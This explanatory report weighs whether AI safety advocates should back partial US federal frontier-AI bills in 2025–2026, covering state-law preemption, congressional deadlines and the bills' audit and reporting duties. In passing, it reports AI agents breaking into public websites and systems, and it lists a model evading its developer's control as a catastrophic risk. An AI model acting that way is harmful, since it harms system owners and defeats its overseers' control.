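# Should AI safety advocates accept a partial federal law or hold out for a stronger one?

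## What is the choice, and who faces it?

Since 2025, the United States Congress has considered several bills that would place safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most versions would also stop states from making some AI laws. None had become law by early December 2026.

The bills divide the groups that campaign for strong rules on advanced AI. These AI safety advocates fear that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. Most of them think the duties on offer are too weak. A partial law adds some safety duties but falls short of what most of these groups say is needed. An advocate can follow an incremental strategy, backing a partial law now and seeking stronger rules later, or can hold out, opposing it in the hope of a stronger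 one.

Sponsors usually offer federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state law, so an advocate who accepts the bill also gives up some of the states' power to regulate AI. The decision would be fairly easy if Congress offered the duties alone, because advocates would gain even from a modest federal audit rule, and California could still demand more.

### One bill, two versions

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and fine violators up to $1 million a day. Licensed outside auditors would check the companies'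 work. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

Advocates had reason to accept the draft because no federal law imposed such duties. But it would also have displaced the frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed, and kept every state from going further during the three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought Congress should not pass it as written because its limits on state law were too broad. He wrote that a similar bill with narrower limits and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

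On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The new version has its own drawback, since its limits on the states have no end date. Advocates who had objected in June got a better bill in seven weeks, but this is weak evidence for holding out in general. The sponsors had published the draft to collect objections, so objecting carried little risk. Opposing a finished bill just before a vote is riskier.

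### Preemption, floors, ceilings and sunsets

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. It applies when state and federal law conflict, or when Congress intends federal law to govern a whole field (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). In express preemption, the statute specifies which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". It left most other state aviation law in place, including airport zoning (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*).

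Four related terms recur in the AI debate:

- A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Many states set a minimum wage above the federal one.
- A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal requirements.
- A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The June draft's limits on state law would have lapsed after three years.
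- A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year one in May 2025.

A federal law can bar states from going further on one subject and leave them free to regulate another, so much of the argument is about how many subjects it should cover. A bill with one-to-one preemption displaces state laws only on the subjects it regulates, so a federal rule on incident reports would replace state rules on incident reports and nothing else. At the opposite extreme, the 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed at AI without putting federal rules in their place.

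Most of the proposals also spare "generally applicable" laws, which cover AI only in the way they cover everything else. A state ban on deceptive advertising, for example, would still apply to an ad written by a chatbot. Other cases are less clear. Courts often presume that Congress did not intend to displace a state's traditional powers over health and safety, but Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption. Bullock adds that no existing preemption statute contains the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Advocates therefore had to weigh what they would give up under that bill without knowing how courts would interpret its central clause.

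### How a bill becomes law

The June text was a discussion draft, a version that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. After introduction, a bill goes to one or more committees. To advance it, a committee holds a markup, a meeting where members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill in September as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

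The House can pass a bill by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by extending debate indefinitely, which is called a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 senators. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that Republicans would need seven Democratic votes. Safety groups get much of their influence from this need for Democratic votes, since a Democrat who hears from them that a bill is too weak has a reason to vote against ending debate.

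Supporters of preemption have looked for ways around the 60-vote requirement. One is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions that have no budget effect, or only an incidental one, unless 60 senators vote to keep them. House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into a reconciliation bill in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

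Another route is to add the measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year or by a fixed date. Members who dislike a single clause hesitate to vote against the whole bill because of it. In November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but the text released that December did not include it.

Small measures sometimes pass the Senate by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this in September 2026 with a bill requiring a company-controlled "kill switch" for AI. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that he saw no other near-term route. He thought an AI bill was impossible before the November election and probably also in the lame duck, the session between the election and the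 new Congress in January.

A bill that passes both chambers still needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to limit what the next Congress can do, because the Trump administration favors light regulation. Unfinished bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The current one ends in January 2027, and advocates who hold out past that date will need sponsors to reintroduce their bill and negotiate it again with different colleagues.

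### The range of positions

Almost everyone in the debate would accept some federal law short of their ideal. They differ over the price.

Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would concede the most. In October 2025 they urged safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI, even if this meant parting from allies who care more about child safety or jobs. Shakeel Hashim called the idea terrible in *A deal not worth making*, published in Transformer, the newsletter he edits. But he also wanted a deal, and would have accepted preemption limited to the subjects of the new federal rules, such as transparency and testing.

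The best-known Washington groups attach conditions of this kind, and their statements changed as the terms changed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake". The group's statement on the FRONTIER Act, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, was milder and welcomed several revisions. Carson still objected that the act would override state laws immediately while the new audit system took years to build, and that the preemption had no expiration date.

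The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan advocacy group, moved further. In February 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, took the incremental approach, backing a bill on federal AI standards and testing and asking Congress to "follow it up" with more (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026). In June he opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By August the Alliance's senior policy manager was urging quick action on a federal framework. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, warned lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption derail it.

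Encode, an advocacy group founded by young activists, followed a similar path. In 2025 it warned that the moratorium would strip Americans of protection against deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that Encode then joined Americans for Responsible Innovation and others in collecting petitions against the June draft's preemption. A month later its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained.

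Calvin's comment comes from *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The release needs some care as evidence because a sponsor chose the quotations, and two of the organizations quoted, Fathom and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, work on the independent auditing that the bill would require. Several of the supporters still asked for changes. The institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Leicht thought the bill was "actually worth going for".

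A broader coalition of more than a hundred signers, including labor unions, consumer groups and the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted stronger terms. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they urged Congress to reject the June draft and asked for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. But they called the audit rules legitimate proposals that Congress should consider separately, and they left room for preemption if federal protections were "far stronger" than the state laws they replaced. They were therefore refusing to trade preemption for the audit rules in this draft, and many of them might well have supported a partial law without preemption.

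Other groups are harder to place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, has endorsed the Chip Security Act, a narrow bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips to curb smuggling. The fund is evidently willing to support a small law, but its endorsement doesn't show what it would want in return for accepting limits on state laws. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, attacked the White House's March 2026 proposal to override state laws. In the institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*, Michael Kleinman accused large technology companies and their allies in the administration of trying to stop states from regulating AI. The institute's aims go well beyond any of these bills. In October 2025 it organized a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far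 exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

Three organizations call mainly for a halt to developing the most advanced AI. ControlAI, based in London, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants an international pause on training the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is one of the oldest AI safety organizations. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the three would consider safety plans and audits enough.

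Still, someone can want a ban without opposing every weaker law. A campaigner for a pause might see an audit law as a useful step or as a distraction, and might oppose it only if they concluded that it would make a pause less likely. The pure all-or-nothing view requires reaching that conclusion about every partial law. None of the Washington groups above has taken that position on the 2026 bills. Bullock thought that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support the June draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its preemption were clearly one-to-one. That is one well-placed observer's estimate, but it is consistent with the friendlier reception the narrower July bill received.

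### The developers and the money

Frontier developers face a different version of the choice because a single set of national rules has commercial value to them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in June 2026. Under the plan, Congress would copy the main rules of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, strengthen the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then preempt the states. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took a different position in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a June *New York Times* essay and called for a federal transparency standard. A developer may support a bill because it settles the rules, while a safety group supports the same bill as a starting point for further rules.

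Money connects some of these actors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light national regulation and opposes many state AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Carson helped found that group and also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, so a leading critic of the preemption bills is politically allied with a company those bills would regulate. Transformer names Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much AI safety work, as its main funder, so Hashim's advice to safety advocates to reject a broad deal came from within their own movement.

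## How have deadlines shaped the federal fights since 2025?

Supporters of accepting a partial law often warn that Congress will soon move on, and that advocates who refuse a weak bill may wait years for another chance. Advocates who hold out are betting that sponsors will offer more when time runs short. Research on lawmaking and bargaining helps explain when each side is likely to be right.

### Policy windows and the deadline effect

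The political scientist John Kingdon studied federal health care and transportation policy in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why officials took up some ideas and ignored others. In his account, three things happen more or less independently. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or changes in the public mood alter what politicians will support. Occasionally all three line up for a brief period, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", he wrote in a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

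According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most policy windows close before anyone achieves a major change, because attention moves to another problem. They conclude that advocates may need to prepare a solution before policymakers become interested. In *Policy Windows*, Hudson draws on Zahariadis to distinguish windows that open on a schedule, such as elections and budget negotiations, from those that can open without warning, such as after a court ruling or a natural disaster. A group that fails to get a clause into this year's defense bill can try again next year, but it can't choose when the public will next become alarmed about AI.

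Public attention may also fail to produce a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later version of Kingdon's theory that splits the policy window in two. During the agenda window, a problem and a possible solution are combined in a proposal. During the decision window, supporters try to get the proposal adopted, and vetoes and party numbers become important. A frightening event can open the agenda window without opening the decision window.

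Kingdon's framework is better at explaining past laws than at predicting new ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers have applied it loosely and given its main terms different meanings. Nobody can measure how long a policy window will stay open, so a lobbyist who says one is closing is guessing, sometimes in order to win support.

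Bargaining experiments can test the effect of deadlines more precisely. In 1988 the economists Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published results from several experiments in which pairs of anonymous players bargained by computer over how to divide lottery tickets that gave each player a chance at a prize. Pairs that had not agreed when time ran out got nothing. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds, a pattern the researchers called the deadline effect. Varying the prizes and what the players knew changed the terms of the deals much more than it changed their timing.

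A deadline can also prevent agreement. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget, after a quiz had ranked one partner above the other. Players earned nothing from the bargaining if they failed to agree. The share of pairs that failed was 4.5% with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds, though even the hurried pairs had time for several offers. Short deadlines raised the failure rate most when the partners' opening proposals were far apart, and they had little effect on the terms of the deals that pairs reached.

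The students in these laboratory experiments both lost everything if they failed to agree, but when legislators fail to agree, existing law stays in force, and one side may like that law. Economists who model bargaining find that when failure would be worse for the bargainers, agreements are more common and cluster more at the deadline. For each deadline since 2025, it therefore helps to ask what would happen if it passed without a deal, and whom that would hurt.

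### The budget bill of July 2025

President Trump wanted to sign the Republican budget bill by July 4, 2025. The House had passed its version, which included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by a single vote in May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. A tight schedule makes such oversights more likely because members have little time to read a large bill.

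In the Senate, the moratorium's main sponsor was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. He tied it to federal broadband money, which gave it the budget effect that reconciliation requires. But the budget bill could pass without the moratorium. If senators couldn't agree on AI, they could remove the clause, and states would keep their power to regulate AI. A failure to agree would therefore hurt Cruz and the companies that wanted relief from state law, but not the moratorium's opponents.

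As the deadline approached, Cruz made concessions to win the support he needed from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety and one of four Republican senators openly opposing the clause. On June 29 they agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum and would have kept the broadband condition.

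An opposing coalition of more than 130 organizations soon pointed out that even an exempted law would lose its protection if it placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. States had written many of these laws to restrict what algorithms do, so the laws burdened AI systems by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the moratorium could cover even the ELVIS Act, a law in Blackburn's own state of Tennessee against imitating a performer's voice without permission.

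Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on July 1, listing privacy and copyright bills that Congress had failed to pass while the states acted. She and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. The budget bill then passed the Senate without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on July 4.

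The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium understates the support it had. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed, and many other Republicans had no reason left to defend it. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and their allies held 47. If all 47 and the four Republican critics, including Blackburn, had voted to strike the clause, the amendment would have passed with 51 votes. If Blackburn had instead kept to her deal, the amendment would have failed in a 50 to 50 tie, and the moratorium would have survived in its five-year form.

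The pressure on Blackburn came mostly from outside the AI safety movement. Cantwell's staff collected opponents' objections to the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The opponents quoted include the children's media group Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America, a dockworkers' union, the Writers Guild of America East and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation is the only one that works mainly on AI policy and advanced AI risks, and its objection there concerned children's safety and the ELVIS Act. Cantwell's staff chose whom to quote, so we can't tell from the list how much each group mattered. Republican governors also wrote to the leaders of both chambers asking them to drop the clause, and they probably had better access to Republican senators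 than most of the listed groups.

Safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, and a full ban on state AI laws would have been a serious defeat for them. But they probably did not decide the result, because they were a small part of a coalition that cared mainly about children, consumers, workers and the authority of the states.

The short deadline pushed Cruz to halve the moratorium, but left him almost no time to win over the groups whose approval Blackburn needed. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new text without its input and released it late at night. With another month, the two offices might have fixed the "disproportionate burden" clause. But opponents had little reason to give them more time, because they preferred what would happen if the talks failed.

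### The defense bill of December 2025

Supporters of preemption next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the military. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The act often includes measures not strictly related to defense (The Star, *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms*, 2025). By November 19, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump publicly backed the idea.

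Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill did not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 Senate votes rather than a simple majority. Most of the bargaining took place before any vote, when senior members of both parties combined the House and Senate versions into a final text. A clause in that text would have been difficult to remove, so supporters of preemption had to persuade a small group of negotiators to include theirs.

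Without the preemption clause, state AI laws would again stay in place and the defense bill could still pass, but adding it might have lost votes in both parties. The negotiators left it out of the text they released on December 7. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reported that the proposal had met strong bipartisan resistance despite support from Trump and leading Republicans. The House then passed the bill 312 to 112, the Senate passed it 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18.

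Cruz had traded a shorter preemption period for votes in June, but nobody publicly did the same in November. Leicht and Ball had suggested their trade in October, yet the public fight the next month was mainly about whether Congress should override the states at all. The measure failed because time ran out, and safety advocates got no better offer.

It is also hard to say who stopped the preemption clause. The negotiators worked in private, and no recorded vote on preemption shows how many members would have opposed it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision" after its removal, according to a news story reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). His opposition mattered because it gave Republicans who disliked the clause a prominent ally. His quarrel with large technology companies began long before the dispute over frontier safety.

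The same negotiators dropped a clause, favored by many safety advocates, that would have restricted sales of AI chips to China and other adversaries. They accepted other AI and cybersecurity provisions. A must-pass bill can carry a small measure that few people oppose, but once a measure attracts organized opposition, leaders can save time by leaving it out, whether it is a safety rule or preemption.

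### The executive order and the White House framework

The day after negotiators released the defense bill's text, Trump announced an alternative, an executive order that he would sign that week. He wrote that the country needed "only One Rulebook" for AI. He signed the order on December 11, a week before he signed the defense bill.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't override a state law by itself, so the December order used powers the administration already had. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. States that kept those laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also asked two White House officials to draft a proposal for Congress.

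After the order, states could face lawsuits and lose money even if Congress did nothing. Previously, they could have enforced their AI laws with little federal interference in that case. Safety advocates deciding whether to trade away state authority now had to consider that states might lose some of it anyway, with no federal rules in return.

The threat gave supporters of preemption some leverage, though less than an act of Congress would have. A state can keep enforcing its law during a court challenge unless the court orders it to stop, and the legal arguments against a state transparency rule are uncertain. Some states were willing to take the risk, including New York, whose governor signed its frontier safety law later in December.

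The order also shows that the administration had learned from the July defeat. It gave instructions that the proposal to Congress should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. Blackburn and the child safety groups had fought for the child safety exemption in June. They now got a version of it without making a deal, so they had lost little by refusing the June compromise. The instructions contained no similar exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk.

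In March 2026 the White House published its framework, which recommended that Congress override state AI laws. The framework was not tied to a must-pass bill or an expiry date, so Congress could decline to act on it. Its main effect was that Republicans learned what the president might sign and Democrats gained a position to bargain against.

### Preemption in exchange for child safety

In June 2026, supporters of preemption offered a trade in which Congress would pass child safety bills and override state AI laws. The offer was separate from the safety plans and audits in that month's Obernolte-Trahan draft and was aimed at different people.

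Child safety groups had been among the most visible opponents of the Blackburn-Cruz text. If federal protections for children satisfied them, the coalition that had beaten the moratorium would lose one of its most popular causes. The remaining groups would find it harder to persuade Republicans, particularly those who agreed with Blackburn about children and had no strong view on frontier AI.

Free speech groups objected to the trade. Such groups have long argued that many online child safety bills encourage platforms to remove lawful speech and to check the age of adult users as well as children, so adding these bills made preemption less attractive to them. Some had already opposed the moratorium for other reasons. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that Congress should not stop states from responding to new problems while there was no comprehensive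 federal AI law.

The trade therefore risked the support of one part of the old coalition to gain the support of another. Congress had not enacted it by early December. No deadline had forced the parties to choose, and the existing federal and state laws stayed in effect.

The offer was a warning to safety advocates that the child safety movement, whose votes and public appeal they had relied on, could accept a bargain containing no rules for frontier developers. Eight months after Leicht and Ball urged safety advocates to make a separate deal, child safety groups were being courted instead. A safety group that holds out because it trusts a broad coalition to block a bad bill has to consider what each ally would accept.

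### The Senate talks

The most promising negotiations of 2026 took place in the Senate. Cruz worked on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, who controls most of the Senate's schedule. They missed their first deadline in the summer, when Cruz's committee cancelled a markup before the August recess. This had almost no immediate effect, because a committee chair can schedule another markup and no existing rule was about to expire.

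In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. AI agents had also recently broken into public websites and systems. In Kingdon's terms, a problem had suddenly become more visible, and proposals to address it already existed. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week.

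The terms under discussion were much more ambitious than anything the moratorium's supporters had offered in 2025. Negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

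In July 2025, Congress nearly stopped states from regulating AI for five years and offered safety advocates nothing in return. Fourteen months later, senators were discussing preemption together with a federal power to stop a dangerous model. Refusing earlier deals may have helped improve the terms under discussion, but AI systems had also become more capable, several states had passed frontier safety laws, and insiders had frightened the public. Improving a draft is also much easier than passing a law, and these terms did not reach a committee vote before the election.

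Disagreement became public almost at once, on September 9, when Cantwell posted on X about her concerns with the talks. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators differed over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely route to a law that year. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Cantwell had her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. As the committee's senior Democrat, she could influence whether enough Democrats would support a bill for it to reach 60 votes.

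Other members pressed for a quick vote. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote asking congressional leaders to take up their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. They said that Congress could not wait much longer and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." In the House, Obernolte and Trahan promoted their FRONTIER Act, while Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch". Members of both parties also founded a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to begin work on a federal framework.

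Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, argues that the parties now cooperate most often in crises. He gives the example of the 2021–2022 Congress, which, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, passed large infrastructure and semiconductor laws and the first major gun safety law in decades. The example is of limited help in judging how fast Congress would act on AI. The infrastructure law passed about ten months after the attack on the Capitol, and the semiconductor law passed about nine months after that. The gun law passed only about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but its sponsors had the support of Senate leaders and a president willing to sign.

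Warnings about AI had put legislation on the agenda, but in September 2026 the people who controlled the next steps were less willing to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. He warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". These statements made a Senate compromise less valuable, because a senator could make a painful concession and still get no law.

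Senator Kennedy tried to avoid the bargaining. Everett and Gold reported on September 16 that he planned to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which required no committee vote and no agreement on preemption. Even if no senator had objected, the House would also have had to pass the bill, and Johnson had already ruled out House action before the election. The kill switch requirement had not become law by early December.

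By the end of September, the Cruz-Klobuchar talks had stalled, less than three weeks after colleagues were expecting a bill within days. Both senators said there would be no committee action before the election, and Cruz said that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The approaching election seems to have reduced the pressure to compromise, because many Democrats hoped to be in a stronger position after it. Lieu had already suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan AI committee if the party won the House. Republicans who disliked regulation could also accept a delay, since nothing would change for developers at the federal level. Failure to pass a bill most hurt people who wanted federal safety rules soon, and they could not bring a bill to the floor themselves.

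Public reporting suggests that the bill stalled because senators disagreed with each other. There is no sign in it that a safety group blocked the bill, although Democrats who wanted stronger terms may have been listening to such groups. It is therefore hard to infer from this case what would have happened if the groups had all backed the draft. Their support might have made it easier for some Democrats to accept preemption, but it would not have removed Johnson's objection or Trump's.

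### The lame duck so far

Congress returned after the November election facing two deadlines. It was expected to finish the annual defense bill, and any AI bill it did not pass would expire when the new Congress began in January. Cruz had said this period was the earliest a markup could happen. By early December, Congress had enacted neither the Senate framework nor the FRONTIER Act.

The defense bill was more useful for passing smaller AI measures. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Members could then bargain over a combined text, as they had in 2025. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold,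 2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption could make it easier for AI companies to cooperate, for example by agreeing on safety precautions.

On December 3 Congress was also considering adding stricter limits on AI chip exports to the bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Negotiators had dropped a chip clause a year earlier, so safety advocates who favor the controls could not count on the bill's deadline to get them passed. If negotiators leave the controls out again, the military still gets its bill, chipmakers keep their current export rules, and supporters have to start over in January.

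A broad preemption bill faces a similar problem in the last weeks of the session. Its supporters can threaten safety advocates with no federal rules this year, but they can't threaten to hold up the defense bill without angering their own party. Opponents can keep the state laws by letting the session end. Safety advocates who want both state authority and federal duties for frontier developers are in a weaker position, because letting the session end preserves only state authority.

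## What would the 2026 bills require, and what state law would they displace?

Advocates had three main proposals for a partial law to consider in 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published two of them, the Great American AI Act in June and the FRONTIER Act in July. Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiated the third, but their talks stalled before they published a text, so its contents are much less certain.

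### Which companies and risks the June draft covers

Much of the Great American AI Act has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its 45 sections include provisions on school programs, labor statistics and research grants. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, treats the frontier model rules as the most important part for many AI companies.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or has started to, counts as a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue exceeded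 $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but no revenue yet would have none of these duties.

The draft's rules concern catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of these ways:

- The model gives someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
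- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition closely matches the concerns of AI safety groups but leaves out most of their allies' concerns. For example, a chatbot that encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves would not meet the definition, no matter how many of them it harmed.

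### Safety plans and incident reports

Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a "frontier AI framework". The plan would have to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft.

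A company could describe all this and still have a poor plan. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's similar law by publishing a cursory, general framework. The June draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these documents, something California cannot realistically do. But the department would not have to do so, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

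Smaller frontier developers, with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, would be exempt from the framework requirement, but they would still have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details if they explained why.

Every frontier developer would also have to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI within 15 days. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards and a loss of control over it. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

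### Whether the auditors' findings bind

The draft's most ambitious idea is a system of outside auditors, called independent verification organizations, that CAISI would license. A large frontier developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the company was following its own plan and whether the plan was good enough.

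A company's precautions are "good enough" to pass if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore approve a model with a real chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, if the auditor expected large enough medical benefits. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

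Companies would choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects this problem to undermine audits under Illinois's law, because the state lacks the capacity to supervise auditors. CAISI could supervise them more closely, and would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short of the standard. But the draft would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

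After each audit, the auditor would send CAISI a list of deficiencies and recommended fixes. Within 30 days, the company would have to report what it had done or planned to do, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. The company could be fined for failing to hire an auditor, withholding records, failing to report, or lying in the report. The draft contains no express penalty for a company that truthfully reports it will ignore the recommendations.

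Bullock thought CAISI might try to fill this gap through its power to write rules for the audit system, but he doubted that courts would read that power so broadly. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim also concluded that the text could not force companies to follow the auditors. But a Trahan aide told him that the introduced bill would require companies to do exactly what the auditor considered necessary. If so, he wrote, it would fulfill many safety advocates' biggest wishes.

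### Money and enforcement

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from auditors and large developers. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill, so CAISI could end up with the duties but a much smaller budget.

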